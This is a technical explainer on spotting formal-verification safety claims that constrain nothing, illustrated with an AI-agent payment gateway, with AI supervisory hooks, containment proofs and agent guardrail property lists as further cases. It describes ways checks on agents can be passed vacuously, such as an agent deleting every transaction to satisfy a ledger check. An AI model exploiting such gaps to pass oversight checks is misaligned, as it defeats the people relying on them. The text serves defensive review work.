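# Tautological safety properties: how to detect verification claims that constrain nothing

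## What a verification claim says and how it can be empty

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system behaves in a particular way. Engineers have applied it to operating-system kernels and distributed systems for years, and they now also apply it to code written by language models and to software that limits what AI agents may do. A computer checks the finished proof, which leaves little room for errors of reasoning, but people can still easily choose the wrong statement to prove. A proof can be correct in every step and have no bearing on safety, because the proved statement would be true of any system or because it concerns a situation that the system never enters.

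### What a verifier does

A verifier starts from a system model, a mathematical description of the system that is usually much simpler than what runs in production. It also takes assumptions, for instance about the inputs or about components that the model leaves out, and a property, meaning a formal statement that permits some behaviours and excludes others. (The properties and assumptions together form the specification.) A trace is one possible sequence of steps of the system. The verifier tries to prove that every trace which the model and the assumptions allow satisfies the property, and the statement that this is so is the verification claim. If M is the set of traces that the model can produce, H the set that fits the assumptions and P the set that the property permits, the claim is

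M ∩ H ⊆ P

Katoen (2019), in the model-checking lecture *Safety and Liveness Properties*, uses a definition without assumptions, in which a system satisfies a property exactly when the property contains all of the system's traces.

The inclusion M ∩ H ⊆ P can hold trivially. It holds for any M if P contains every possible trace, and for any P if M ∩ H is empty. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about programs with a contract, which consists of a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. Any program verifies if the precondition is false for every input or the postcondition is true for every output.

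Several techniques are called verification or are closely related to it. In testing, engineers run the system on chosen inputs and compare the results with what they expected, so they see only some of the traces. Model checking covers all the traces of a model, on every input sequence. Ball and Kupferman recount in *Vacuity in Testing* that this is why it appealed to people used to incomplete test suites. Program verifiers work on source code. In the programming language Dafny, for example, the author writes specifications next to the code, and a static verifier checks the code against them without running it. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI system constructs the proof, often of a very general statement, and a small program called the kernel checks it. A runtime invariant is a condition that a monitor checks while the system runs. The check proves nothing about other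 runs, but it can catch a violation in the current one.

None of these techniques protects against an empty statement. According to Lean's documentation, checking a proof is useful only if the formal theorem matches its intended informal meaning. Runtime checks have the same problem. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) describe an example from their own software for supervising AI agents. The check accepted a ledger if debits equalled credits and every transaction had a category, so an agent could pass it by deleting all the transactions. They found 47 checks with this kind of defect in code that had already shipped and passed review.

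### Safety properties

The standard definition of a safety property comes from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops just repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set of such sequences. Informally, a safety property stipulates that some "bad thing" never happens. The formal version adds that the bad thing must happen at an identifiable point and that nothing afterwards can repair it. For every execution σ outside P there is a number i such that no continuation β of the first i states, written σᵢ, brings the execution back into P:

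σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P

A safety property can be described by the set of traces it excludes, each of which goes irreparably wrong after finitely many steps. "No large payment goes out without an approval" is a safety property. "Every payment request eventually gets an answer" is what Alpern and Schneider call a liveness property, because the answer may still come however long the request has waited.

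Their definition sets no minimum on how much a safety property must exclude. The set of all executions meets it, because there is no σ outside the set on which the condition could fail. (They note that it is also the only property that is both a safety property and a liveness property.) So someone can truthfully claim to have proved a safety property that excludes nothing. A system can also satisfy a safety property trivially. The newsletter Computer Things points out that an idle system satisfies every safety property, since it never does anything bad. For example, a payment service that refuses every request never makes an unapproved payment.

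### Five claims about a payment gateway

AI agents that handle money are a convenient example. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) reports that these agents now stop for approval before they send a payment. Commercial software exists to enforce this. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a service that intercepts an agent's tool calls and can block a transfer unless an approval came earlier in the session.

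Imagine a much simpler gateway between an agent and a payment system. At each step it carries out one of three actions: a read, a small payment, or a large payment, meaning one over $1,000. A single bit records whether a human approval is on file. That makes six possible combinations of action and bit, and the worrying one is a large payment with the bit at 0. The gateway also computes a risk score for each request, by feeding the output of a trained model through a sigmoid function, a standard S-shaped curve. Its vendor presents five claims, each with a valid proof:

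- (A) The risk score lies between 0 and 1.
- (B) Every action is a read, a small payment or a large payment.
- (C) Every large payment has an approval on record. The proof uses a model in which large payments never occur.
- (D) Every large payment has an approval on record. The proof uses assumptions that contradict each other.
- (E) Every large payment has an approval on record. The assumptions are consistent, and large payments do occur in the model.

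Only claim E gives a buyer any information about unapproved payments.

Claim A holds because the risk score is a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Since e⁻ˣ is positive for every real number x, the denominator exceeds 1 and the score falls between 0 and 1. This would be true even if the scoring model were untrained or an attacker had replaced it. An engineer may still have good reason to check the range in running code, because in floating-point arithmetic an undefined input produces an undefined score, which the proof over the real numbers does not cover. Claim B follows from a type declaration. If the author of the formal model declares that an action has three possible values, no trace with a fourth value exists. In the deployed gateway, actions may well arrive as text from outside, and an unknown word could appear there, but the formal model cannot represent it. Claims A and B are true by construction,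 or tautological, meaning that they hold for every system with the same types and definitions, whatever it does.

Certora, which makes a verifier for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), has a tool that checks for such cases. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* defines an invariant as trivial if it holds in all possible states, not just the reachable ones, and gives x·x ≥ 0 as an example. Certora's *Checking Specifications* has an example that is harder to spot, a rule that compares a receiver's balance after a transfer with itself, though it appears to compare the balances before and after.

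The property in claim C excludes any trace that contains a large payment without an approval, but the claim can still be empty because of the model. Suppose the engineers built the model from a test configuration with a spending cap of $500. Then no trace contains a large payment, so "if this is a large payment, an approval is on record" holds at every step. The proof would still succeed if one replaced the second half of that sentence with a false statement. Ball and Kupferman illustrate this with the property "every request is eventually followed by a grant" in a system that never sends requests, where the part about grants has no effect on the result. This is called a vacuous pass. It depends on both the property and the model, so the same formula can pass vacuously now and become informative once the engineers lift the spending cap.

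Vacuous passes are common, and Ball and Kupferman quote a figure of 20% for first verification runs on new hardware designs. A vacuous pass can also reveal a bug. *ESBMC-PLC* (2026), a study of a verifier for industrial control programs, found that 2 of 207 properties were vacuous. One of them was vacuous because a program meant to alternate between pumps never ran the second pump.

In claim D, the assumptions contradict each other. Say one engineer assumes, based on the agent's configuration, that no request exceeds $1,000, while a colleague who wants to focus on the dangerous case assumes that the request does exceed $1,000. Each assumption is reasonable by itself, but no trace meets both. M ∩ H is therefore empty, and the verifier can prove both that every large payment has an approval and that no large payment has one. Contradictory assumptions make every claim that rests on them empty,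 whereas the model in claim C still contains reads and small payments that other properties might usefully constrain.

Real contradictions are often harder to see. Tomb and Joshi (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, give the example of a search function whose contract guarantees a position strictly between two given positions in a list. The contradiction appears when other code calls the function with positions 0 and 1, which have no whole number between them. Dafny can then prove that an element of the list [42, 43] equals 45, and by default it gives no warning. Certora's verifier has a similar default, according to Certora's *Vacuity*. If a rule's requirements contradict each other, it marks the rule as verified even when the assertion is literally "false".

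Claim E has neither defect. Its assumptions are consistent, and the agent in its model requests large payments, sometimes with an approval on record and sometimes without, so a faulty gateway can fail the check. For example, a gateway that skipped the approval test when retrying a payment after a timeout would produce a forbidden trace. A property is substantive if some plausible faulty version of the system would violate it.

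In *TrustBound*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) give a full-sized example. They used Lean to prove when a payment service for AI agents can account for every past payment and exclude further ones under authority it granted earlier. They set out the model, five assumptions and the theorem separately, so that a reader can question each. Then they removed eight premises one at a time, such as the rule that the service must record a payment before authorising it. All eight altered proofs failed, which is decent evidence that the theorem depends on these premises.

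### Properties that exclude something and still fall short

Claim E requires an approval to be on record but does not tie it to a particular payment. Suppose a manager approves $1,200 for a supplier and the bit stays at 1. If the agent then sends $50,000 to somebody else, the trace still satisfies the property. A property is weak if it excludes some behaviour but still admits behaviour that its author meant to forbid, so a substantive property can also be weak. Pollishetty and Cargill designed their gateway to close this kind of gap. The user's phone signs a digest (a short fingerprint) of the exact call the agent proposes, and the gateway executes only that stored call. A stronger version of claim E would require a matching approval for each large payment.

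Specifications of ordinary code have the same weakness, and it is easy to miss. Wang and colleagues found that only 42.3% of the machine-written artifacts accepted by a verifier passed three further checks without a flag. They describe a function that should return a shortest list from a collection. The contract requires the result to have the right length but not to come from the collection, so [9] is an acceptable answer for [1, 2] and [3]. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. Its specification requires the result to satisfy a condition called MaxCorrect, which, despite its name, accepts any number that isn't negative. Code that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] therefore verifies.

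Other properties do constrain the system, perhaps even strongly, but not in the way the safety claim requires. Many faulty gateways would violate the property "The gateway writes every payment to the log before executing it." But this property doesn't require a human to approve the payment, and a verifier will not detect the error if somebody cites the proof as evidence that the agent cannot spend large sums alone.

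Relevance also comes in degrees. Even if every large payment has a matching approval, the agent could spend $54,000 without anyone's consent by making sixty payments of $900. The property also doesn't cover payments that bypass the gateway. Nandi and colleagues have to assume that every route to a payment passes through their service, and they call ensuring this the critical obligation for anyone who deploys it.

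### The order of the checks

A reviewer can look for these faults in the following order.

1. Is the property true by construction? This takes only the property and the definitions it uses. Certora's tautology check, for instance, strips away the preconditions and operations and tests the assertion alone.
2. Are the assumptions consistent? The reviewer adds the assertion "false" at the end and runs the verifier. If it finds a proof, no trace gets that far.
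3. Does the property's trigger ever occur? For the gateway, the reviewer looks for a witness, meaning a trace that contains a large payment with its approval. AWS builds a related check into its tool for writing policies, which flags conditions that nothing can satisfy.
4. Would a faulty system fail? The reviewer makes a mutant, a copy of the system with one deliberate small change such as a deleted approval test, and repeats the proof. Mutants that still pass point to a weak property.
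5. Does the property support the safety conclusion? This takes knowledge of the deployment, including what else the agent can reach and what the people relying on the system are worried about.

One obvious reason to begin at the top is that the first checks take less time. Tomb and Joshi built a check for contradictory and redundant assumptions into Dafny and timed it on four bodies of code. The median time per query changed by between −4% and 6%. Total time rose by between about 20% and 73%, which they attribute to a small number of very hard queries. Vempaty and colleagues have an even faster filter, which takes under 10 milliseconds per component to check whether a postcondition refers to the specification at all, though a condition defined simply as "true" would pass it. Testing mutants requires a new verification run for each one, and judging relevance takes the time of people who understand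 the deployment. Starting at the top also avoids some false alarms. Certora recommends starting with its basic mode, which looks for contradictions and trivial invariants, because some of the rules that its advanced mode flags are good ones.

The order also affects how a reviewer should interpret the results. Because claim D's assumptions contradict each other, the verifier accepts every mutant of the gateway, including the one with no approval test. A reviewer who started with mutants would conclude that the property was weak and try to strengthen it, which would not help. The search for a witness is similarly ambiguous, because it finds no witness for either claim C or claim D. A reviewer can treat the missing large payment as a fact about the model only after establishing that the assumptions are consistent.

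## Testing whether a property is true by construction

A property that is true by construction holds whatever the system does. A reviewer can test for this by keeping the types and definitions that the property uses, letting everything else behave arbitrarily, and looking for a violation. If none exists, the proof gives no information about this particular system.

### The removal test

1. Write out the exact formal statement and unfold every definition in it.
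2. Keep the types and those definitions. Drop the assumptions and the rest of the system model.
3. Havoc the system, which means replacing each component with one that may return any value of its type at any step.
4. Ask a solver for a trace that violates the property.

Writing out the exact statement is worth the trouble. In *WitCert* (2026), a project on compressing the working memory of language models, outside reviewers twice refuted a formula, and both times the written statement differed from the one that held. The project now prints its theorems directly from Lean.

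The test replaces M ∩ H in the verification claim M ∩ H ⊆ P with U, the set of all traces that the types allow, and checks whether U ⊆ P. If the solver finds a trace outside P, then some system with these types would violate the property, though perhaps not one that anybody would build. If the solver times out, the test is inconclusive.

The idea comes from model checking. Rozier and Vardi (2007), in *LTL satisfiability checking*, proposed it as a sanity check for properties in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for statements about how a system behaves over time. They use a "universal" model that generates every possible trace over the property's basic propositions, so a formula that holds there holds everywhere. Their example is □(b₁ → ◇b₂), meaning that whenever b₁ holds, b₂ holds then or later. Suppose b₁ is "the amount is over $1,000" and b₂ is "the amount is not $1,000 or less".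 These are equivalent, so the formula is true of every system. According to Rozier and Vardi, the vacuity checks of the time missed this case. (A formula may also have just one part that is redundant in every model, a milder fault that researchers call inherent vacuity.)

Maude's *LTL Model Checking*, part of the documentation for a formal modelling language, describes a module that checks whether an LTL formula is a tautology. But Rozier and Vardi tested eleven algorithms that translate formulas into automata, and found that the tools often gave wrong results without warning. Those tools date from 2006, but it still seems sensible to try any new setup on one formula that is obviously a tautology and one that obviously isn't.

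For claim A, that the gateway's risk score lies between 0 and 1, the reviewer keeps the sigmoid and lets the trained model return any real number x. Many solvers handle exponentials badly, but the only relevant fact about e⁻ˣ is that it is positive, so an arbitrary positive y can stand in for it:

```
y > 0
score = 1 / (1 + y)
score < 0  or  score > 1                      -- no solution
```

Claim B, that every action is a read, a small payment or a large payment, is even simpler:

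```
type Action = Read | SmallPayment | LargePayment
a : Action                                    -- any value
a ≠ Read  and  a ≠ SmallPayment  and  a ≠ LargePayment    -- no solution
```

For claim E, the solver immediately returns a one-step trace, a large payment with the approval bit at 0. It returns the same trace for claims C and D, which use the same property. The faults in C and D are in the model and the assumptions, which the test discards. So finding a violation only means that the reviewer should go on to the next check. The solver would also find a violation of "no payment exceeds $10 billion", though a buyer would learn little from such a loose bound.

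The results for A and B depend on what the reviewer held fixed. If the score may be any real number, not just a sigmoid output, the solver can return 7. If an action may be any text, the solver can return "refund". Claim A is therefore empty for a reader who assumes the sigmoid is applied, and slightly informative for one who suspects it is missing. Anyone who reports the result of a removal test should list what they held fixed.

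A second run, this time with the assumptions kept, is also useful. If the violation disappears, the property follows from the assumptions alone, and the system model contributed nothing. (Contradictory assumptions would produce the same result, so the reviewer has to rule them out separately.)

### Bounded scores

Softmax and clipping functions produce bounded outputs, just as the sigmoid does:

```
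softmax(z)_i  = e^(z_i) / sum_j e^(z_j)       -- positive, and all outputs sum to 1
clip(x)       = min(max(x, 0), 1)             -- between 0 and 1
```

A weighted average of numbers between 0 and 1 also lies between 0 and 1, so more elaborate scores often stay in that range by construction too. *Cortex* (Dinu and Zeba, 2026) describes a supervisory layer for coding agents and a score for how closely an agent's work matches a reference. The score is an average of two components, each clipped to the range from 0 to 1, with weights 0.6 and 0.4. It would stay in that range even if the underlying text comparison returned random numbers.

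Some theorems add detail about a score's formula but no information about the world. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026), a mathematical theory of selection and persistence, includes Lean proofs that an "ethical score" falls with harm, rises with benefit and never exceeds a "welfare score". These proofs would catch a sign error in the formula, but they hold for any harm figure, including a wrong one. The paper acknowledges this kind of limit and notes that one of its theorems, `rom_simplex_invariant`, proves less than its name suggests. Its name implies that a set of proportions remains a valid set of proportions, but the theorem proves only that their rates of change sum to zero. This keeps the total constant but doesn't by itself stop a proportion from going negative.

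*Formally Verified Patent Analysis* (2026), which combines machine learning with Lean, follows a good rule for such cases by treating the machine-learning component's match scores, and every computation that depends on them, as untrusted.

The number of machine-checked theorems is a poor guide to how much someone has proved. *WitCert* has 34, but according to its appendix, 4 are core results and many of the other 30 are boilerplate.

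### Type invariants in TLA+

TLA+ is a specification language for concurrent and distributed systems. A TLA+ model describes the possible initial states and the possible steps, and an invariant is a condition that must hold in every state the system can reach. Authors conventionally include one called TypeOK, which lists the permitted values of each variable. For the payment gateway it would be:

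```
TypeOK == /\ action   \in {"read", "small", "large"}
          /\ approved \in {0, 1}
```

TypeOK resembles claim B, but it is not a tautology in TLA+. TLA+ variables have no declared types, so a step of the model can assign any value to them, and the removal test finds a violation such as `approved = "yes"`. TypeOK would also fail if, for example, the author recorded each approval by adding 1 to the bit, because a second approval would set it to 2. But a gateway that ignores approvals altogether still satisfies TypeOK, which only checks that the model's variables hold values of the right type, so it is very weak evidence of safety.

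Type invariants are often listed with stronger properties. *TraceFix* (2026), which repairs coordination protocols for AI agents, checks "basic type invariants" together with deadlock freedom and the rule that two agents never hold the same lock. Anyone told that all the properties passed should ask for the result of each one. *AgentRFC* (2026) makes this easy by checking each of its 11 invariants on agent protocols separately, on the grounds that a combined check stops at the first violation.

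### Lean structures that contain their own proof

A structure in Lean is a record with named fields, and a field can hold a proof. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, uses this to define a safe policy for an AI system that learns by exploring. In simplified form:

```
structure SafeExplorationPolicy where
  policy           : S → Lottery A
  safetyValue      : S → A → Real
  safetyThreshold  : Real
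  safety_guarantee : ∀ s a, policy s a > 0 → safetyValue s a ≥ safetyThreshold
```

For each state `s`, the policy gives a probability distribution over actions. The last field requires that every action with positive probability meet the safety threshold. The theorem "every SafeExplorationPolicy is safe" can therefore be proved in one line by citing that field.

This isn't necessarily a problem, because creating a record of this type requires supplying the proof, which could be hard to do for a particular policy. But whoever creates the record also chooses `safetyValue` and `safetyThreshold`. If they set both to 0, the last field requires only that 0 ≥ 0, and any policy qualifies, including one that always takes the most dangerous action. The remaining fields concern utility and don't prevent this. Li describes the guarantee as "an inviolable barrier against catastrophic actions". Getting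 closer to that would require fixing the safety measure and the threshold outside the record, before anyone proposes a policy.

Li's definition of aligned preferences contains an even clearer tautology. The comment above the field reads "The AI avoids catastrophic outcomes":

```
safetyConstraint : ∀ p x, isCatastrophic x → p x > 0 → ∃ q, pref q p
```

Here `p` and `q` are gambles over outcomes, and `pref q p` means that the AI considers `q` at least as good as `p`. For every gamble `p` with some chance of catastrophe, the field requires a gamble `q` that the AI considers at least as good. But `q` can be `p` itself, because under Li's axioms every gamble is at least as good as itself, so even an AI that prefers catastrophe to everything else meets the condition. That AI would fail a stronger version in which `q` carries no chance of catastrophe and the AI strictly prefers `q` to `p`.

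The neighbouring field, which is supposed to make the AI defer to human preferences, has a different fault:

```
deferencePrinciple : ∀ p q, (∀ r, humanPrefs p r → humanPrefs q r) → pref p q
```

This field is not a tautology, but it appears to be backwards if `humanPrefs` takes its arguments in the same order as `pref` and the human preferences are transitive. It would then require the AI to like `p` at least as much as `q` whenever people like `q` at least as much as `p`. The removal test can't detect this, because the property excludes a great deal. None of this affects Li's main result, a formalisation of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem on expected utility.

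Cruder versions appear in machine-written Lean. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean-GAP*, had six AI systems translate 1,966 algebra exercises into Lean. They searched the output for patterns such as a theorem whose conclusion is `True`, which Lean accepts. A language model judged between 1.3% and 20.2% of the translations vacuous, depending on the system that wrote them. Lee and colleagues did not calibrate the model's judgments against experts, so they treat the figures as a comparison between systems. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) tries to prevent the problem in its prompt, which forbids trivial identities such as `answer = answer` and adds a requirement close to the removal test: "the theorem must be false if the answer is wrong".

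### Circular definitions of safety

A safety claim is circular if "safe" means whatever the safety mechanism permits. Dinu and Zeba's supervisory layer runs a set of checks, called hooks, before the agent acts. Their definitions amount to:

```
admissible(H) = { a : no hook blocks action a after history H }
execute(a)    = a if a ∈ admissible(H), otherwise refuse
```

The agent therefore executes only admissible actions. This remains true if the reviewer replaces the hooks with arbitrary ones, or if there are no hooks, which the definition explicitly allows. Without hooks, every action is admissible, including deleting the company's database.

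To get from "admissible" to "safe", Dinu and Zeba assume that every relevant effect passes through the checks first and that at least one hook blocks each unsafe action in the specified class. It follows that no such action executes, but this conclusion is little more than a restatement of the assumption. Evidence of safety has to come from showing that the hooks cover the unsafe actions. Dinu and Zeba say that safety in this sense doesn't follow from the mathematics of the filter, and that a benchmark has to measure coverage separately. A reader who sees only the sentence "the agent executes only admissible actions" would miss that.

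A result can also be only partly circular. The safety theorems in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) guarantee that every output marked VERIFIED descends from a real tool call and that every accepted proof step is type-correct. The guarantee about type-correctness is true by construction if "accepted" means accepted by Lean's kernel, because the kernel is a type checker. The guarantee about tool calls is substantive, because a faulty pipeline could mark an output VERIFIED when no tool had run.

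The remedy is to define safety without mentioning the filter. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) starts with a policy P and calls a gate sound if every sequence of actions it lets through complies with P. A gate that blocks everything would be sound, so the paper separately defines a transparent gate as one that never blocks or changes a compliant sequence. A faulty gate could fail either condition. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a set of guardrails for agents that use tools, defines the meaning of its policy language in temporal logic, independently of the code that enforces it. One example rule lets an agent write to a resource only after reading it. The enforcement code could differ from the logical definition, so a proof that they agree is informative.

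### What range and type facts are good for

A range fact that is useless as a theorem can be a good assertion in running code:

```
score = sigmoid(model(request))
assert 0 <= score <= 1
```

If somebody deletes the sigmoid while tidying the code, a raw model output such as 3.7 triggers the assertion. A score of NaN ("not a number") also triggers it, because any comparison with NaN is false. Writing the assertion as `not (score < 0 or score > 1)` would be equivalent for real numbers, but it would accept NaN.

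Clipping can also hide the error. In Python, `min(max(x, 0), 1)` returns NaN when `x` is NaN, while `min(1, max(0, x))` returns 0. A gateway that used the second version would give every payment a risk score of 0 whenever its model returned NaN, and a range assertion after the clipping would still pass. It is better to check the value before clipping it.

Type invariants are useful inside other proofs. To prove that a system stays safe forever, one usually looks for an invariant Inv that meets three conditions:

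Init ⇒ Inv,  Inv ∧ Next ⇒ Inv′,  Inv ⇒ Safe

Init describes the initial states, Next describes a single step, and Inv′ is the invariant after that step. The middle condition covers every state that satisfies Inv, including states the system can't reach. If Inv didn't include TypeOK, the condition would also cover states where the gateway's approval bit is "yes" or 17, and the proof might fail for that reason alone.

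*TLAPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write TLA+ proofs, shows how such supporting invariants develop. In one example, an agent tries to prove that two nodes never use a shared resource at the same time. It proposes an auxiliary invariant, gets a counterexample from the TLC model checker, and adds the missing condition. The agent can test whether steps preserve the invariant by starting TLC from all the states that satisfy it. TLC can list those states only if something, often TypeOK, restricts each variable to finitely many values.

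### The objection from correct-by-construction design

Engineers sometimes choose types that make a bad action impossible to express. Suppose the gateway's only payment function accepts an `Amount`, a type with no values above $1,000. "No payment exceeds $1,000" is then true by construction, and the removal test would classify the proof as empty. But the agent still can't make a larger payment through that function. The short proof is arguably an advantage, because the constraint doesn't depend on complicated code that might contain a mistake.

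The objection is right that a narrow type can be a better safeguard than a complicated check, and a reviewer would be wrong to dismiss the design because its proof is trivial. But the proof isn't evidence that the buyer is protected, since it would be equally valid if `Amount` existed only in the formal model and the deployed gateway accepted any number. The type protects the buyer only if something forces the real system to respect it.

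So the reviewer should ask what the test held fixed, and whether the real system can act outside it. In this example the test held `Amount` fixed, but the deployed agent probably sends text, which a parser converts into an `Amount` or rejects. A faulty parser might read cents as dollars, or the agent might have a bank password that lets it bypass the gateway.

The reviewer can then repeat the test using the outer interface's type, letting the incoming request be any text and the parser return any number. The solver now finds a violation, so "Whatever text arrives, the gateway sends no payment above $1,000" is a substantive property, and proving it for the actual parser would be useful. Whether the agent can bypass the gateway still depends on the deployment.

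Which components the reviewer havocs also matters. *Containment Verification* (2026) havocs the AI and keeps the software around it. Its guarantee is strong because it holds for every strategy the AI can express through the action type, even if the AI behaves badly. The guarantee would be empty only if it also held after havocking the surrounding software. It depends on an explicit assumption that connects events in the model to real external effects.

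*PerMIT* (2026) proves theorems in Lean about the memory of AI agents. The theorems cover arbitrary agent strategies and compare runs under independently chosen attacks. Under the stated conditions, the logs, operations, replies and protected data are the same in the compared runs. An interpreter that let an attacker's text alter protected memory would violate this, so the theorems depend on the interpreter that the project verified. The paper also lists the parts not checked in Lean, including its probability bounds and the protocol for sharing memory between users.

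No proof about the model can establish that the real system stays inside the type. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) uses Lean to check its formal core and explicitly states other claims as assumptions, such as that its operating system hooks catch everything. A reviewer can use a list of such assumptions to decide which evidence to ask for next.

### Properties from published lists

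*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) proposes 30 properties for systems in which a "host" agent plans a job and delegates parts of it. It labels the host properties HP and the task life cycle properties TL. *AgentVerify* (2026) offers 23 property templates for AI agents, numbered φ1 to φ23.

None of these 53 properties is a tautology as written. If the predicates are left open, so that "approved" or "allowed" can be true or false at any step, then for each property there is a system that violates it. But verifying a real system requires defining the predicates, and a careless definition can make a property true by construction. The table gives some examples. In it, D is the host's plan, EE is an external agent or tool, VM(EE) means that EE has passed validation, and PII is personally identifiable information.

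| Property | A faulty system that violates it | A definition that would make it empty |
|---|---|---|
| HP8: invoke(sub_task) → sub_task ∈ D | Runs a task that an attacker inserted after planning | Every sub-task is a node of D by type |
| HP9: invoke(EE) → VM(EE) | Skips validation for an agent it has used before | VM(EE) means that the host agreed to call EE |
| HP10: a sub-task has "no dependencies on other uncompleted sub-tasks" | Invests the money before the risk calculation finishes | None that seems likely |
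| φ1: "Writes never contain PII" | Saves a customer's passport number | PII means whatever the write filter blocks |
| φ7: "High-risk tools require prior approval" | Drops the approval check when it retries a call | None that seems likely |
| φ9: "Only allowed tools invoked" | Runs a tool that the administrator has disabled | The allowed list is whatever the dispatcher accepts |
| φ20: "Responses to humans never deceptive" | Reports a successful backup after the backup failed | Deceptive means blocked by the reply filter |

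HP8 is borderline even in the original paper. Allegrini and colleagues introduce a sub-task as a node of the plan, and if a modeller encoded that as a type, the property would be true by construction. Elsewhere their invocation function accepts a general payload, and under that reading the property constrains the system. For HP9 they assume that the validation module works correctly, so a proof would show that the host consults the module, but not whether the agents that pass are safe.

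A property can constrain behavior and still be poorly chosen. HP11 allows the host to answer the user only after it has invoked every sub-task, but it is too weak because it doesn't require any of them to have finished. AgentVerify's φ8, "Delete never followed by email", is too strict. In one of its test scenarios, the user asks the agent to delete a temporary file and email a summary to a manager, so an agent that follows the instructions in order violates the property. The scenario's explanation mentions a missing human approval, but the template has no exception for approved actions.

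The removal test fails for HP15, which requires that the host can reach a state in which it replies to the user, written EF(Resp). A havocked system can do anything, including reply, so it satisfies HP15, and the test as described would wrongly classify the property as a tautology. The test works for properties that every trace must satisfy. For a property that requires only some possible path, the reviewer has to look for a system with the same types that lacks such a path. A host that never replies is enough to show that HP15 is not a tautology. The formula is also weaker than its English description, which says that a reply is "always" possible. EF(Resp) requires a path to a reply from the starting state, whereas AG EF(Resp) would require one from every reachable state.

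AgentVerify also has a tool that generates formulas from English requirements and screens out some vacuous ones, such as □(false → q). The screening matches known patterns in the formula's syntax, so it could easily miss Rozier and Vardi's example with two equivalent conditions, and it would not flag "Only allowed tools invoked" if the allowed list came from the dispatcher.

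## Checking that the assumptions are consistent and the code is reachable

The removal test can't detect the fault in claim D, where two assumptions contradict each other. A reviewer catches it by keeping the assumptions and dropping the property.

### Why a contradiction proves everything

Written for a program verifier, claim D looks roughly like this:

```
1  assume amount <= 1000      -- from the agent's configuration
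2  assume amount > 1000       -- to focus on the dangerous case
3  assert approved == 1
```

Many verifiers use a solver to search for values that satisfy the assumptions but violate the assertion. If there are none, the assertion counts as proved. Here line 1 allows only amounts up to $1,000, and line 2 rules out all of those. At line 3, the solver searches for an amount that satisfies lines 1 and 2 together with an approval bit other than 1. No amount satisfies both lines, so the proof succeeds whatever the bit is, and it would succeed even if line 3 were `assert false`.

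Every successful proof of this kind ends in an unsatisfiable query, so unsatisfiability is a sign of contradictory assumptions only when the query leaves out the negated goal. In the blog post *The Most Dangerous Word in AI Coding*, wintrover describes a query with three statements: an error occurs exactly when a type differs from the expected type, the type is the expected one, and an error occurs. Wintrover calls this a broken model that the tool reported as "Verified". But the third statement appears to be the negated goal, and the first two are consistent. If so, the proof is legitimate, though nearly trivial.

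### How contradictions get in

Verifiers usually check a function's precondition wherever other verified code calls it, so a contradictory precondition shows up at the first call. But a function at the top of the program has no such caller. *No Smoke without Fire* (Blanchard, Correnson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a C function that requires both `x < 0` and `x > 0` and promises to return 42. The function returns `x`, yet Frama-C/WP, a verifier for C, proves all of its goals. In the payment gateway, the function most exposed to this mistake would be the one that receives requests from the agent.

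Helper functions cause trouble when they have a contract but no code yet, because the verifier accepts the contract without checking it. Blanchard and colleagues describe a helper whose contract requires it to add 1 to a number in memory and also to change nothing in memory. The verifier then proves that a program which starts with 0 and calls this helper once returns 42.

A wrong axiom about a library has the same effect on every proof that uses it, and the library may be part of the verifier itself. Tomb and Joshi found an inconsistency in the background axioms that Dafny generated about newly allocated objects. Dafny's developers have since fixed it. Blanchard and colleagues found errors of this kind in WP's standard library, so they turned most of its axioms into proved lemmas.

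The contradiction can also lie partly in the tool's settings. By default, Certora's verifier ignores runs in which the smart contract reverts (cancels the transaction). An example in Certora's tutorial requires an amount to be larger than the user's balance, then subtracts it from that balance. The subtraction always reverts, so no run reaches the end of the rule and `assert false` passes, even though nothing in the rule itself looks contradictory. Certora's *Built-in Rules* warns that a method that reverts on every input makes every rule that calls it vacuous, and that the most likely cause is the settings for unrolling loops.

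Contradictory assumptions also occur in formalized mathematics. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, describe a project to translate a reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. In one theorem, the assumption that a list of zeros of the Fresnel integrals was complete contradicted the assumption that the list had a certain order. A language model had compared an English translation of the theorem with the source and judged it faithful. The project found the contradiction only when reviewing the proof.

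### Trying to prove "false"

The simplest check is a smoke test, in which the reviewer replaces the real assertion with `assert false` and runs the verifier. For claim D the proof succeeds, which means that no execution satisfying the assumptions reaches the assertion. For claim E it fails, as it should, because an amount of $1,200 satisfies the assumptions.

Frama-C/WP automates this with the option `-wp-smoke-tests`, which is off by default. It tests function entries, loops, branches and the points after calls, but it skips most straight-line code, where one test at the start covers the statements that follow. According to the *WP manual*, a smoke test is "Failed" if any prover proves false and "Passed" if every prover gives up or runs out of time. The default time limit is two seconds. When a test fails, WP also marks the contradictory requirements or the loop as "False if reachable".

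Many verifiers assume that an assertion holds in the code that follows it. An `assert false` inserted by hand as a smoke test in the middle of a function can therefore make everything after it provable. Frama-C's specification language has a separate keyword, `check`, for a statement that the verifier tests but does not assume afterward.

In Certora's verifier, `--rule_sanity basic` checks whether any run can reach the end of a rule when the tool ignores the rule's assertions. The check adds an entry called `rule_not_vacuous` to the report and marks that entry with a yellow icon if no run reaches the end.

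### Asking for an example

If a verifier fails to prove `false` from the assumptions, they may be consistent, or the solver may have missed a contradiction. One concrete input that meets all the assumptions shows that they are consistent. To find one, the reviewer can delete the assertion and use the solver to generate values. For claim E, it might return an amount of 1,200 and an approval bit of 1, which anyone can check by hand. An input that makes the program reach the assertion is even better, because a contradictory helper contract could rule out every run before that point.

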